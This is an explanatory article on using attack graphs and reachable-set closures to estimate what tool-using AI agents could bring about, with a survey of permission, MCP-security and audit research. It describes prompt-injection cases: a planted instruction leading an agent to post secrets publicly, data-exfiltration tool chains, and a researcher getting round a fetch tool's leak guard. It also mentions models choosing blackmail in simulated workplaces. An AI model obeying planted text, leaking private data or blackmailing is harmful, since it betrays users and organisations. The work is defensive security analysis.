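# Measuring an AI agent's reachable power with attack graphs

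## Agents, permissions and attack graphs

An attack graph maps the steps by which an attacker could move from a starting position in a computer system to a goal, such as stealing a file or controlling a server. Security researchers have drawn them for computer networks since the 1990s, because an intruder often needs to exploit several weaknesses in a row, each making the next one accessible. The same reasoning applies to AI agents. An agent is an AI model that acts by calling tools, often over many steps, and one call can make a later call possible or more harmful. One proposal is therefore to use attack graphs to work out everything an agent could bring about by chaining its tools, and to judge the agent on that basis.

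### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that lets it use tools, which are named operations such as reading a file or sending a message. The program scans the model's output for requests in a fixed format, each giving a tool's name and inputs. It runs the requested operation and adds the result to the text given to the model. The model then requests another tool or gives its answer.

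The program must run each operation under an account. It logs in to the mail server or the file store with a credential (a password, key or token), and that system checks what the account may do. A permission is a right to do one thing directly, and an agent can use every permission that its accounts hold. A tool's description may mention one folder when the account it runs under can open all of them. A deployment is the model together with its tools, credentials, data, surroundings and any other agents, so the same model can be part of a harmless deployment and a dangerous one.

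Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools and lists each one's name, plain-language description and expected inputs. Any agent software that follows the standard can connect to any such server, so a single agent can have tools written by people who have never heard of each other.

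In a survey reported by Zorz (2026) in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said they now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. While 84% said they could see how their AI systems access data, 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. A quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option.

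Everything an agent reads reaches the model as text, whether it is the developer's instructions, the user's request or an email that a tool has just fetched. In a prompt injection, somebody exploits this by planting text that the agent reads and treats as an instruction. Programmers faced a similar problem with databases, where attackers put commands into form fields, and they controlled it by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equally firm separation. *Why Threat Modeling is the Best Defense for AI Agents* (2026), an article from the security company Snyk, cites a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that these models cannot reliably distinguish commands from data.

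### A small attack graph

The same article contains a demonstration small enough to draw in full. A software team has an agent that investigates failed builds, the automatic processes that assemble and test a program. The agent has one tool for reading private build logs, which it needs to find the error, and another for posting comments on the team's issue page, which outsiders can also read. Each permission is reasonable, and a reviewer could readily approve each one, but build logs sometimes contain passwords and keys. In the demonstration, an outsider hid an instruction in the description of a proposed code change. Both tools worked as their developers intended, but the agent followed the instruction and posted four secrets from the log in a public comment.

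To draw this as an attack graph, an analyst first lists conditions, which are statements about the system that can be true or false. Four are true at the start: the agent may read logs, the agent may post comments, the log contains a secret key, and the issue page is public. Two are initially false: the agent holds the key (meaning that the key is in the text the model works from), and the key is public. The last is the forbidden outcome, which the people responsible have decided must never be reached.

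Next come the steps. A step is an action that needs certain conditions and makes others true.

| Step | What it needs | What it makes true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the log | The agent may read logs; the log contains a key | The agent holds the key |
| Post a comment | The agent may post comments; the issue page is public; the agent holds the key | The key is public |

The two calls form a tool chain, a sequence of tool calls in which an earlier one makes a later one possible or more harmful. The agent could always post comments, but the log gives it something damaging to put in them.

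Analysts commonly draw the result as either a state graph or a dependency graph. In a state graph, each node is a state of the whole system, defined by which conditions are true and which are false at one moment. Six conditions allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but only three can occur here: the starting state, the state in which the agent holds the key, and the state in which the key is public as well. The graph is a row of three nodes joined by two arrows. A dependency graph has a node for each condition and each step, eight in all. Arrows run from the conditions a step needs to the step, and from the step to whatever it makes true. The dependency graph is bigger in this example, but the number of possible states doubles with every condition an analyst adds, so the state graph can become much bigger for larger systems.

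The reachable set contains every condition or state that some sequence of possible steps can bring about from the start. An analyst can find the reachable conditions by working in rounds. R₀ is the set of conditions true at the start. R₁ adds everything made true by steps whose preconditions are all in R₀, R₂ extends R₁ in the same way, and the procedure stops when a round adds nothing. The final set is called the closure. This procedure relies on monotonicity, the assumption that no step takes away a condition an earlier step gained. In the example, R₀ has four members, R₁ adds "the agent holds the key", R₂ adds "the key is public", and R₃ is the same as R₂. The forbidden outcome is in the closure, so the deployment allows it. If the agent had no permission to read logs, the closure would contain only the starting conditions. Removing just its permission to comment would let the agent get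 the key but not make it public.

The table has no row for the outsider's hidden instruction because the agent could post the key without it, for instance by pasting too much of the log into an honest summary. The instruction only makes this more likely. An analyst who wanted to know what an outsider could achieve would add planting the text as a separate step, which requires that outsiders can write something the agent reads.

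Reachable power is what an agent could bring about in a given deployment by any chain of steps, whether or not it would. The reachable set is an analyst's estimate of that power, and its accuracy depends on the list of conditions and steps. If the analyst forgets that the issue page is public, the graph will look safe even though the deployment is just as dangerous. The losses can be large. According to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), attackers who had broken into an engineer's computer at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance used one of the company's own AI tools to help take over two wallet developers' machines in October 2026, and began draining $6.3 billion nine days later.

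### Permission and authority

Nobody gave the build-log agent permission to publish secrets, so a list of its permissions would not show that it could. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral dissertation on how programs can cooperate without having to trust each other, distinguishes permission from authority. Permission covers what a program may do to the things it can access directly, while authority covers the effects it can cause, directly or through other programs.

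Miller's example has two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to write to a system file. Bob does not, but he may send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks into the file, Bob has the authority to write to it without having permission. His authority comes partly from the permissions that let him message Alice and let her write to the file, and partly from Alice's behavior. If she checked his requests and refused most of them, he would have less authority under the same permissions.

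A second demonstration by Snyk follows this pattern almost exactly. One agent has permission to query a customer database and another has permission to post to a company's chat channels, and neither has the other's access. A user asks for a report on the top customers and wants it shared in the chat. A coordinating agent passes the database agent's output to the posting agent, which posts what it receives. Customers' names, email addresses and balances then appear in a channel that outside partners can read, without any attacker being involved. The database agent has no permission to post, but it has the authority to do so because the posting agent plays the part of Alice.

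What should someone compute, then, before approving an arrangement that must never let Bob reach some object? Looking up Bob's current permissions is trivial, but Miller classes it as unsafe, because the lookup misses indirect access. Bob's exact eventual authority would settle the matter, but it depends on how every program along the way will behave, and Miller calls that intractable. His solution is to compute a set that is certainly too large. If even the oversized set does not contain Bob's access to the object, the true set cannot contain it either. He considers two such sets. The topology-based bound looks only at who may access what, and assumes that every program might do anything its permissions allow. The behavior-based bound also takes account of what some of the programs are known to do, such as a filter that removes passwords. Each set lies inside the next:

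current permissions ⊆ eventual permissions ⊆ eventual authority ⊆ behavior-based bound ⊆ topology-based bound

The topology-based bound is easy to compute and never approves a dangerous arrangement, but it rejects many acceptable ones. Miller preferred the behavior-based bound, which is also safe and rejects fewer acceptable arrangements. His definitions were informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble, Miller et al., 2016) later proposed formal ones.

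Reachable power is much closer to authority than to permission, since reachable power and authority both cover the effects an agent can cause, including through others. But Miller counted only what programs can do within the official rules of the system and set aside hidden channels of communication, while an attack graph can also include steps that break the rules, such as exploiting a software flaw. Another difference is that Alice is an ordinary program whose code someone can inspect, whereas the intermediary in an agent deployment may be another language model. If nobody can say with confidence what that model will refuse to pass on, a cautious analyst has to assume it might pass on anything, which pushes the estimate toward the topology-based bound and its false alarms.

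### Where attack graphs came from

The attack tree is an older relative of the attack graph. Its root is the attacker's goal, which is split into subgoals, down to basic actions. The subgoals are either alternatives (any one will do) or parts (all are necessary). Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, trace the idea to Weiss in 1991 and Amoroso in 1994, who borrowed it from reliability engineering, where similar trees show how component failures cause a machine to fail. The security writer Bruce Schneier made attack trees famous and often gets sole credit for the name, which first appeared in a 1998 paper he wrote with Salter and others. In the same year, Phillips and Swiler, in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, proposed generating graphs of attacks automatically. Each node was a stage of an attack, typically a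 machine, a level of access to it and the changes made so far. Each edge was a single action by the attacker or by an "unwitting assistant", such as a user who runs a malicious program. Phillips and Swiler argued that existing scanning tools listed separate weaknesses but did not find linked attacks, which could do more harm than any one weakness. A graph assembled from known pieces could also contain complete attacks that nobody had seen before. Phillips and Swiler acknowledged that others had already drawn attacks as graphs, and Dacier and colleagues had independently developed a closely related "privilege graph". By 2002, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, described combinations of exploits as the typical way into a network.

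### Three separate questions

Phillips and Swiler fed their system a library of attack steps and two further files. A configuration file described the network. An attacker profile described what the attacker was assumed to have, such as skill, money or an automated toolkit. They did not try to model how the attacker would choose to behave. For an AI agent these are three different questions, and a good deal of confusion comes from answering one of them with evidence about another:

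- What does the deployment allow?
- What is the model able to do?
- What does the model tend to do?

Reachable power depends mainly on what the deployment allows. In the build-log deployment, a key can still become public if the team swaps in a more careful model.

Ability depends on skill. Copying a key from a log into a comment takes hardly any, so ability barely matters in this example. But if a chain runs through a server flaw that only an expert could exploit, whether that step belongs in the graph depends on the model. Upgrading to a stronger model can then extend what the agent can reach, even if its permissions stay the same. Phillips and Swiler handled this by analyzing the same network against attackers with different levels of skill. Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, also measure ability. A model may do very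 well on a test of hacking skill and still be unable to attack anything from a deployment that gives it no network access.

A model's propensity is how often it does something it is able to do. Snyk's build-log demonstration shows that the leak can happen but gives little evidence of how often it would. Even a low rate matters, because agents run many times and attackers can retry. Snyk cites Anthropic's work on web-browsing agents, which treats even an attack success rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk. If a hundred attempts each had an independent 1% chance of working, at least one would work about 63% of the time. Propensity also matters when there is no attacker. Snyk points to other Anthropic experiments in which models in simulated workplaces chose harmful actions, including blackmail, that nobody had prompted them to take.

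## When approving tools one at a time is not enough

Reviewing an agent's tools separately takes much less work than drawing an attack graph. The reviewer approves or rejects each tool based on the worst the agent could do with it. This is enough for some deployments, but it fails when a harmful step needs several things at once and the agent can collect them from different tools, as the build-log agent did with a secret key and a public issue page.

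### Steps that need several conditions

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes this failure mathematically. Its model has a set V of capabilities, which correspond to the conditions in an attack graph, and a list of steps. Each step (S, T) means that an agent with every capability in S can get every capability in T. This structure is a directed hypergraph, a graph in which one arrow can start from several nodes. In an ordinary graph, each arrow starts from a single node, so an agent needs only that node to follow it.

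Suppose an agent starts with the set A. Its closure, cl(A), is the smallest set C that meets two requirements:

- C contains everything in A.
- For every step (S, T), if C contains all of S, then C also contains all of T.

The word "smallest" matters because the full set V also meets both requirements. Spera computes the closure in rounds, as in the build-log example.

He then chooses a forbidden set F, and counts A as safe if cl(A) contains nothing from F. His theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof needs only three nodes. Let V = {u₁, u₂, f}, let f be forbidden, and let the only step be ({u₁, u₂}, {f}). Then:

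- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ cannot reach f, but an agent with both can. In the build-log deployment, u₁ could be the secret key, u₂ the ability to post publicly, and f the publication of the key.

Removing a capability from a safe set always leaves a safe set, because an agent with fewer capabilities can never reach more. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) makes the same point about agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. It notes that skills can be unsafe together even if each is safe alone, though a safe combination can't contain an unsafe skill. A reviewer can therefore reject a tool that is unsafe by itself without looking at the others. However, approving a tool by itself doesn't establish that it is safe to combine with others.

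### Booking a trip, round by round

Spera's main example is a travel agent that begins with two capabilities, understanding a customer's request and looking up the customer's profile. Eight steps lead from these to ten more capabilities.

| Round | What the agent gains | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Understanding the request; customer profile | Nothing (available from the start) |
| 1 | Flight search; hotel search; visa check | Understanding the request |
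| 2 | Price optimization | Customer profile, flight search and hotel search |
| 3 | Flight booking | Price optimization and visa check |
| 3 | Hotel booking | Price optimization |
| 4 | Itinerary | Flight booking and hotel booking |
| 4 | Travel insurance | Flight booking |
| 4 | Local activities | Hotel booking |
| 5 | Discounted bundle | Flight booking, hotel booking and travel insurance |

A sixth round adds nothing, so the closure has all 12 capabilities. Four of the eight steps need more than one capability, and the one in round 2 is a bottleneck. An agent that could only understand the request would gain just the two searches and the visa check, because it could not optimize prices without the profile. An agent with only the profile would gain nothing. The two separate closures contain a total of five capabilities, compared with 12 for an agent that starts with both. If flight booking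 were the forbidden outcome, a reviewer who looked at the two starting capabilities separately would approve each one, and an agent given both could book flights.

### When separate reviews are enough

If every step needed only one condition, separate reviews would be reliable. To see why, take anything an agent can reach from A ∪ B and trace it back. Each step has a single precondition, so the trail never branches, and it ends at one starting condition that belongs to A or to B. An agent holding only that set could have followed the same trail. It follows that

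cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B)

and if neither closure on the right contains a forbidden outcome, the one on the left can't either. Spera states the equation only for closures that do not overlap, but the argument works for overlapping ones as well.

A reviewer can easily conclude that a deployment meets this requirement when it doesn't. An agent that passes one tool's output to another needs both the output and the second tool, and usually a permission too. If the reviewer takes the second tool for granted and doesn't list it as a precondition, the step will appear to have only one precondition.

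Spera argues that an ordinary graph cannot express a joint requirement unless somebody adds an artificial node to represent "and". This is less of a problem for attack graphs, because the step nodes in a dependency graph already represent "and".

Spera examined 900 recorded multi-tool tasks from two public collections to find out how common joint requirements are, and found at least one in 42.6% of the tasks (95% interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. TaskBench came with labels showing which tools depend on which. For ToolBench, Spera used an automatic rule and had two people label a tenth of the tasks by hand. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. He planned to repeat the count on two more collections but reported no results for them.

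Both collections date from 2023, and agents have changed a lot since then, so the rate today could be quite different. The tasks were also ordinary. The 42.6% estimates how often a model with only single-condition steps would misdescribe a task, but it does not directly measure how often tools combine into something harmful.

### Errors and precedents

Some of Spera's other results are wrong. Let f(B) = |cl(A ∪ B)| − |cl(A)| be the number of extra capabilities an agent can reach if it starts with B as well as A. Spera claims that f is submodular, which means that a new item never adds more to a larger collection than to a smaller one inside it. His three-node example contradicts this. When A is empty, u₁ or u₂ alone adds 1 capability, but the two together add 3 because the agent can then also reach the forbidden node. So u₂ adds 1 to an empty collection and 2 to a collection that already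 contains u₁.

Spera uses the claim to support a greedy method of choosing capabilities, which always picks the one with the largest immediate gain. For submodular gains, a classic theorem guarantees that this method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. That guarantee can fail here. Suppose two items unlock ten others only when the agent has both, while a third item unlocks one other by itself. With two picks, the greedy method takes the third item first and ends with a gain of 3, counting the picks themselves, while the best pair gains 12.

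The same three nodes are a counterexample to a lemma behind Spera's "safe audit surface", a list meant to cover everything an agent could safely acquire. According to the lemma, anything an agent can safely add must be the only missing ingredient of some step. But an agent with nothing can safely add u₁, even though the only step needs two ingredients it lacks. Neither error affects the definition of closure or the proof about unions, which is short enough to check by hand.

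The union result is also not new, as Spera acknowledges. Logicians had long known that rules of the form "if a and b, then c" behave this way, and security researchers had spent decades studying attackers who combine privileges. He presents his contribution as a precise version for AI agents. He has a commercial interest in it because he works for Minerva CQ and, according to a footnote, a provisional patent protects the methods.

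### Harmful ingredients in real tools

A theorem about three nodes can't show whether the tools people actually install combine in dangerous ways. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected 1,360 MCP servers, with 12,230 tools, from three public directories. To study prompt injections that make an agent collect private data and send it to the attacker, they looked for tools that bring in outside text, tools that read private data, and tools that send text out.

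A language model labeled each tool from its description. Three reviewers then checked the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. This procedure flagged 5,666 tools (46% of the total). Judged against the reviewers' decisions, 85.5% of the model's labels were right, and the model found 98% of the risky tools. The 98% is probably too high, because the reviewers may well have missed some of the same risks as the model. They worked from the model's own summary and reasoning, with the original description for reference, and averaged about 21 seconds per tool.

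A tool's description covers only what the tool is supposed to do. Zhao and colleagues then ran the flagged tools inside a real agent application, using marked dummy data where they could, and confirmed a risky capability in 1,062 of them (8.7% of all the tools). The other flagged tools may also be risky, but some were hard to test. About 30% of the servers required hard-to-get accounts with outside services, and others needed elaborate setups or would not run reliably.

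Of the 1,062 confirmed tools, 1,043 supplied one ingredient of the theft, 17 supplied two, and two supplied all three. A reviewer looking for a single tool that could carry out the whole theft would have found two in 12,230. Testing only the last tool in a chain has the same weakness. In work on SCAN-MCP, a system for checking tool chains, running the last tool alone reproduced none of 19 confirmed effects.

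To test whether popular tools could be combined to leak data, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of them and tried each chain ten times. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. One of the nine used only the tools of a single email server, which was enough because a mailbox holds private messages, receives text from strangers and can send replies.

The researchers tried one chain of tools with several models and five agent applications, and the results varied widely by model. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in more than 70% of theirs. Because the chain was the same throughout, these results measure the models' propensity to leak data. A team relying on GPT-5's refusals would have to test again whenever it changed the model.

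Researchers have since found similar combinations among agent skills. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) introduces KnotScryer, a program that searches for dangerous chains of skills that each passed a marketplace's checks. It found 612 chains that the researchers considered high-confidence violations, and exploitation succeeded 79.2% of the time on average across nine pairings of agent software and model. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) covers only pairs of skills and makes more cautious claims. It presents most of its findings as "structural candidates", because two skills can fit together in theory without the combination being exploitable.

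Longer chains call for even more caution. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) considers a scenario in which a hidden instruction lies dormant in many agents until a later message activates it, and the agents then destroy data and its backups. Matsuoka found published evidence for the separate parts, but no documented attack that completed the whole chain.

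### Two cheaper rules

Zhao and colleagues confirmed 487 tools that bring in outside text, 406 that read private data and 190 that send text out, which makes about 37 million possible trios. A team can check whether its own deployment has all three capabilities instead of examining every trio.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) proposed this check for data theft. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. In Spera's terms, the theft is a single step with three preconditions, so removing any one blocks it. When many paths overlap, finding the smallest set of things to remove is much harder. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found the combination, and noted that GitHub's MCP server had all three by itself. Product makers usually fixed such flaws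 by closing the outbound channel, but they cannot protect a user who installs tools from several sources that together complete the trifecta.

Willison's running weblog collection, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, includes a direct use of the idea. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. Planted instructions can still reach the model, but it has fewer ways to send anything out. Outbound channels can be hard to recognize, however. Anthropic had designed the page-fetching tool in its Claude chatbot so that the model could not put private data into a web address it had constructed. In July Willison reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had got around this with a series of page visits, each of which the tool allowed. The choice of pages revealed a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has closed the gap, but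 someone filling in a three-item checklist beforehand could easily have recorded that the tool had no way to leak data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the check to harms other than theft. It names three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state (alter or delete something, for example) or communicate externally.

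An agent may have at most two of these three within a session. If it needs all three, a person must approve its actions, or the developers must have some other reliable check. Meta based the idea partly on Willison's work and partly on a 2019 guideline for the Chromium browser (*Chromium Docs*, quoted in Willison, 2025). Under that guideline, programmers should combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

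Meta gives examples of how to drop a property. A travel assistant can ask the customer to confirm each booking or payment, which restricts C. A web research assistant can use an isolated browser without the user's logins, which removes B. A coding agent with access to internal systems can filter out material from untrusted authors, which removes A. An agent can also change which properties it has during a session, for instance by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

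The build-log agent has all three properties, because it reads text written by outsiders, sees logs that can contain secrets, and posts in public. A reviewer can use the rule to flag the agent in a minute, without building an attack graph.

### What the rules miss

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule because his own covers only data theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram labeling every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

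With Ayzenberg's answer, the rule still holds, but B becomes much harder to check. Someone has to know every important system the agent could affect, including any it gets into partway through a task by finding a password. That requires working out the reachable set, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

Human approval also provides little protection. Zhao and colleagues cite figures showing that about 20% of new users of one coding agent, and over 40% of experienced ones, let it run without asking for approval. Users who are asked may not pay attention. In an Anthropic experiment that Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. Anthropic calculated that its automatic checker, called auto mode, would have blocked 89% of those commands.

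Meta intended its rule to last only until developers could reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, and there are signs of progress. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tried 72 injection scenarios on Claude models running in auto mode, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded. Even if the attempts were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and the history of such defenses supports him. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which he had described earlier, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses. They got past most of these defenses more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had mostly found attack success rates near zero.

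The rules also reject many uses that people want. An email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches old messages and sends replies has all three properties, and Meta acknowledges that some sought-after uses will not fit. Miller's topology-based bound also rejects arrangements that people want, but unlike either rule, it never approves a dangerous one.

A team whose agent fails the Rule of Two can often drop a property or add a check without drawing an attack graph. A graph is more useful when the team wants to keep all three properties and show that private data still cannot get out. It also helps when an agent passes only because somebody decided that a tool had no outbound channel or that a system was not sensitive, since drawing the graph requires the analyst to write down the steps behind that decision.

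The clearest reason to use a graph is that harm can occur without an attacker. Meta lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the dangers its rule does not cover. Snyk's leak of customer balances into a shared chat channel is an example. If the company trusts its own database and the employee who asked for the report, the deployment has no untrustworthy input and passes both rules. An analyst computing the deployment's closure would find the leak in two rounds. In the first, the database agent can get the balances, and in the second, the posting agent can put them in the channel.

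## Listing what the agent starts with

An analyst computes a closure from the conditions that are true at the start, so the analyst first lists what the agent holds and what surrounds it. Rules for turning each entry into possible steps come later, and they can't make up for a missing entry.

### Why the unit is the deployment

An inventory of the model alone would omit most of what determines an agent's reachable power, including its credentials and environment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that has read-only credentials in an isolated test environment with the same product holding credentials for live systems. The vendor's documentation can establish the product's capabilities, but each copy's access depends on how the bank has configured it.

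Their working draft proposes a standard record, called a profile, for each agent that a financial institution runs. It identifies the deployment by at least seven items:

- the model and its version
- the program around the model, with its policy settings
- the tools, including every MCP server and the tools it offers
- the credentials and roles
- the operating environment, including where the model runs
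- the accountable owner
- the time at which this configuration was in force

If the agent works with other agents, the profile also covers how they communicate, who may delegate what to whom, how credentials pass between them, and what they can do together. For example, one agent might retrieve data, a second might use it to build a transaction, and a third might submit the transaction.

Each important entry is listed with its source, which may be a test, the running configuration, a signed document, or a named owner's statement. An entry with no evidence is marked absent. Recording sources is useful because they can conflict. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a policy that specifies read-only access while the agent's credential also permits writing. The institution compiles the most basic profile from documents and settings, without running anything, and notes the conflict there. For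 a higher grade, it has to test what the agent can do. An analyst estimating reachable power should go by the credential, because a graph based on the policy would leave out every step that needs write access.

Some deployments have no fixed list of tools. The payments company Stripe, for example, has a platform that connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and the selection on such platforms can differ from session to session. Hsu and colleagues suggest giving such a platform its own profile, which sets a ceiling on what any session can do and requires software to enforce it. An analyst could use this ceiling in place of the missing list. Like Miller's bounds, it would include capabilities that many sessions never have, but it would be safe to rely on if the enforcement works.

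The profile is still a proposal, and Hsu and colleagues say the next step is to compile profiles for real deployments. They expect that institutions with a mix of older systems may find it hard to list every tool an agent can use. If an owner cannot produce the list, they recommend scrutinizing the deployment closely, however little autonomy the agent is supposed to have.

### Agent-BOM

Software companies often keep a bill of materials for a program, which lists its components and helps them find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers extend the idea to agents. Their Agent-BOM is a graph that a program can search, written as

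B = (A, V, E, α)

where A is the set of agents, V the set of nodes, E the set of directed links between nodes, and α a function that attaches security details to them. These details include where a piece of text came from, how far to trust it, and whether a user confirmed an action.

The nodes form two layers and are connected by four families of links. The static layer holds what exists before a task begins: agents, their code, models, prompts, tools, skills and long-term memory. The runtime layer holds what appears during a task: outside content, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and observations.

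| Family of links | What it connects | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structural dependency | Parts of the static layer | An agent loads a tool |
| Runtime evolution | One runtime node to another | A piece of context influences a decision |
| Cross-layer binding | The runtime layer to the static layer | An action invokes a tool or writes to memory |
| Cross-agent propagation | One agent's part of the graph to another's | An agent delegates a task |

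Li and colleagues built a version for OpenClaw, an agent program that can read files, keep memories, send email and work with other agents. They used GPT-5 as the model and constructed the graph in four stages:

1. Before the agent runs, the software reads the static nodes from code, configuration files, prompt templates, and descriptions of tools and skills.
2. While the agent runs, the software collects logs of model calls, tool calls and file access, and turns them into runtime nodes.
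3. Extra recording code inside OpenClaw captures what ordinary logs leave out, such as how the program assembled the full prompt and how the model's output affected later actions.
4. The software joins the nodes with links and attaches the security details.

Only the first stage produces an inventory of what the agent starts with. The second and third record what the agent did, because Li and colleagues designed Agent-BOM for auditors who reconstruct incidents. A tool that the agent has never called does not appear in the runtime layer, but everything the agent could do with it still belongs in the reachable set. The runtime layer can, however, reveal mistakes in the static one, for instance if a log contains a call to an unlisted tool.

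Li and colleagues tested Agent-BOM on four attacks, which involved a poisoned memory, a malicious skill, a tampered message between agents, and an agent with forged authority. Together the attacks covered ten categories of risk published by OWASP, a software-security nonprofit. Each time, the graph connected the attack's origin to the damage. This is good evidence that the format can represent such attacks, but weaker evidence that an auditor would find an unfamiliar one, because the researchers staged the attacks themselves and did not report how often their rules raise false alarms on harmless activity. They also acknowledge that the graph will be incomplete if the agent software keeps only coarse logs or does not record memory use and messages between agents.

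### Accounts that change along the way

Agent-BOM stores an agent's identity and role as attributes of the agent or of other nodes. This works well if each agent always uses the same account, but the account can change several times within a task.

The security company SpecterOps sells BloodHound Enterprise, software that maps attack paths, the routes through accounts and permissions by which someone who controls an ordinary account could gain control of a more powerful one. In July 2026 the company extended it to agents in Microsoft Entra, the system many organizations use to manage accounts. This description comes from the company's own product announcement, *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026), which contains no test results.

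Suppose an employee with few permissions uses an agent that a colleague made in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The colleague set the agent to log in to other systems with the colleague's own credentials. The agent can also start workflows in Power Automate, Microsoft's workflow automation tool, and these run with credentials saved in the workflow.

| What happens | Whose permissions count |
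| --- | --- |
| The employee opens the agent | The employee's |
| The agent opens a document store | The maker's |
| The agent starts a workflow | Those of the account saved in the workflow |
| The workflow starts a second workflow | Those of the account saved in the second workflow |

After the first row, the employee's own permissions no longer matter. The document store receives a login by the maker and cannot detect that somebody else asked for the file. In Miller's terms, the employee has authority over the documents without permission.

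Shamir describes three ways this gets worse. A maker may publish an agent that requires no login, which gives anonymous visitors a route to whatever the maker can open. A co-author may be able to rewrite the agent's instructions while it still uses the maker's credentials. Entra also has blueprints, templates that can own several agent identities. An attacker who takes over a blueprint may gain all those identities, each with its own access.

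Besides an agent's permissions under one account, the inventory therefore has to include who may use the agent, who may edit it, and which account each connection uses. A configuration review can supply many of these facts separately. BloodHound joins them to its existing map of the organization's accounts, so a path can continue from the agent into the rest of the company's systems.

SpecterOps left out some links that it could not yet collect and validate reliably, including the sharing of saved connections, permission to run a workflow but not edit it, and many relationships in Azure AI Foundry, another Microsoft platform for agents. BloodHound adds a link for "this agent acts as that account" only when it has confirmed that the agent does not use the permissions of the person asking. Miller's method instead includes everything that might be possible. BloodHound's stricter rule should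 keep false alarms down, so a path it finds deserves attention. But if it finds no path, a link may be missing, so the result is not evidence that the deployment is safe.

### Powers that a description leaves out

The list can also miss entries because developers write the tool descriptions and may leave out something important. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a program that looks for powers such as running commands, writing files and opening network connections. An analyst can compare its findings with the developer's description.

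Its static method searches a server's Python code and tool descriptions for telltale words and patterns, without running anything. Its dynamic method runs the server in an isolated container and sends it hostile inputs, while a monitor in the operating system records the commands, files and connections the server uses.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static method flagged both Python servers and none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it cannot yet analyze. The dynamic method flagged all nine, but the collection had no safe servers, so a program that flagged everything would have done equally well. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to malicious tools. The dynamic method may have been reacting to something those servers had in common.

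The program also analyzed 491 samples from MCPTox, a test collection of tools with harmful instructions hidden in their descriptions, and flagged 367 of them (74.7%). Huang and colleagues report a detection rate of 100%, but this counts only the samples that contained the signs the program looks for. The program rated 92.3% of the risks as low and the rest as medium, so a team that blocked only high-risk tools would have let all of them through.

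Searching for patterns can miss disguised code and flag harmless code that happens to match. Running the server reveals what disguised code does only if the test inputs trigger the hidden behavior. The right code can also be hard to find. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SCAN-MCP project could not match 9,654 of 90,200 tools (10.7%) to the code behind them. A cautious analyst would assume that such a tool can do anything its account allows.

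### One coding agent's tools

For *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) asked a commercial coding agent to list every tool available to it in one session. The agent found 143 tools, of which 43 were visible at the start. The other 100 appeared after it used a search operation that loads more tool definitions. An inventory made at the start would have missed 70% of them.

The agent also sorted the tools by what they could bring about, using ten broad kinds of effect:

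- writing a file in its isolated workspace
- starting a process
- reaching the network
- changing the code repository
- changing an external service
- publishing something
- reaching a person
- starting another agent
- acting at a future time
- reading secrets stored in its environment

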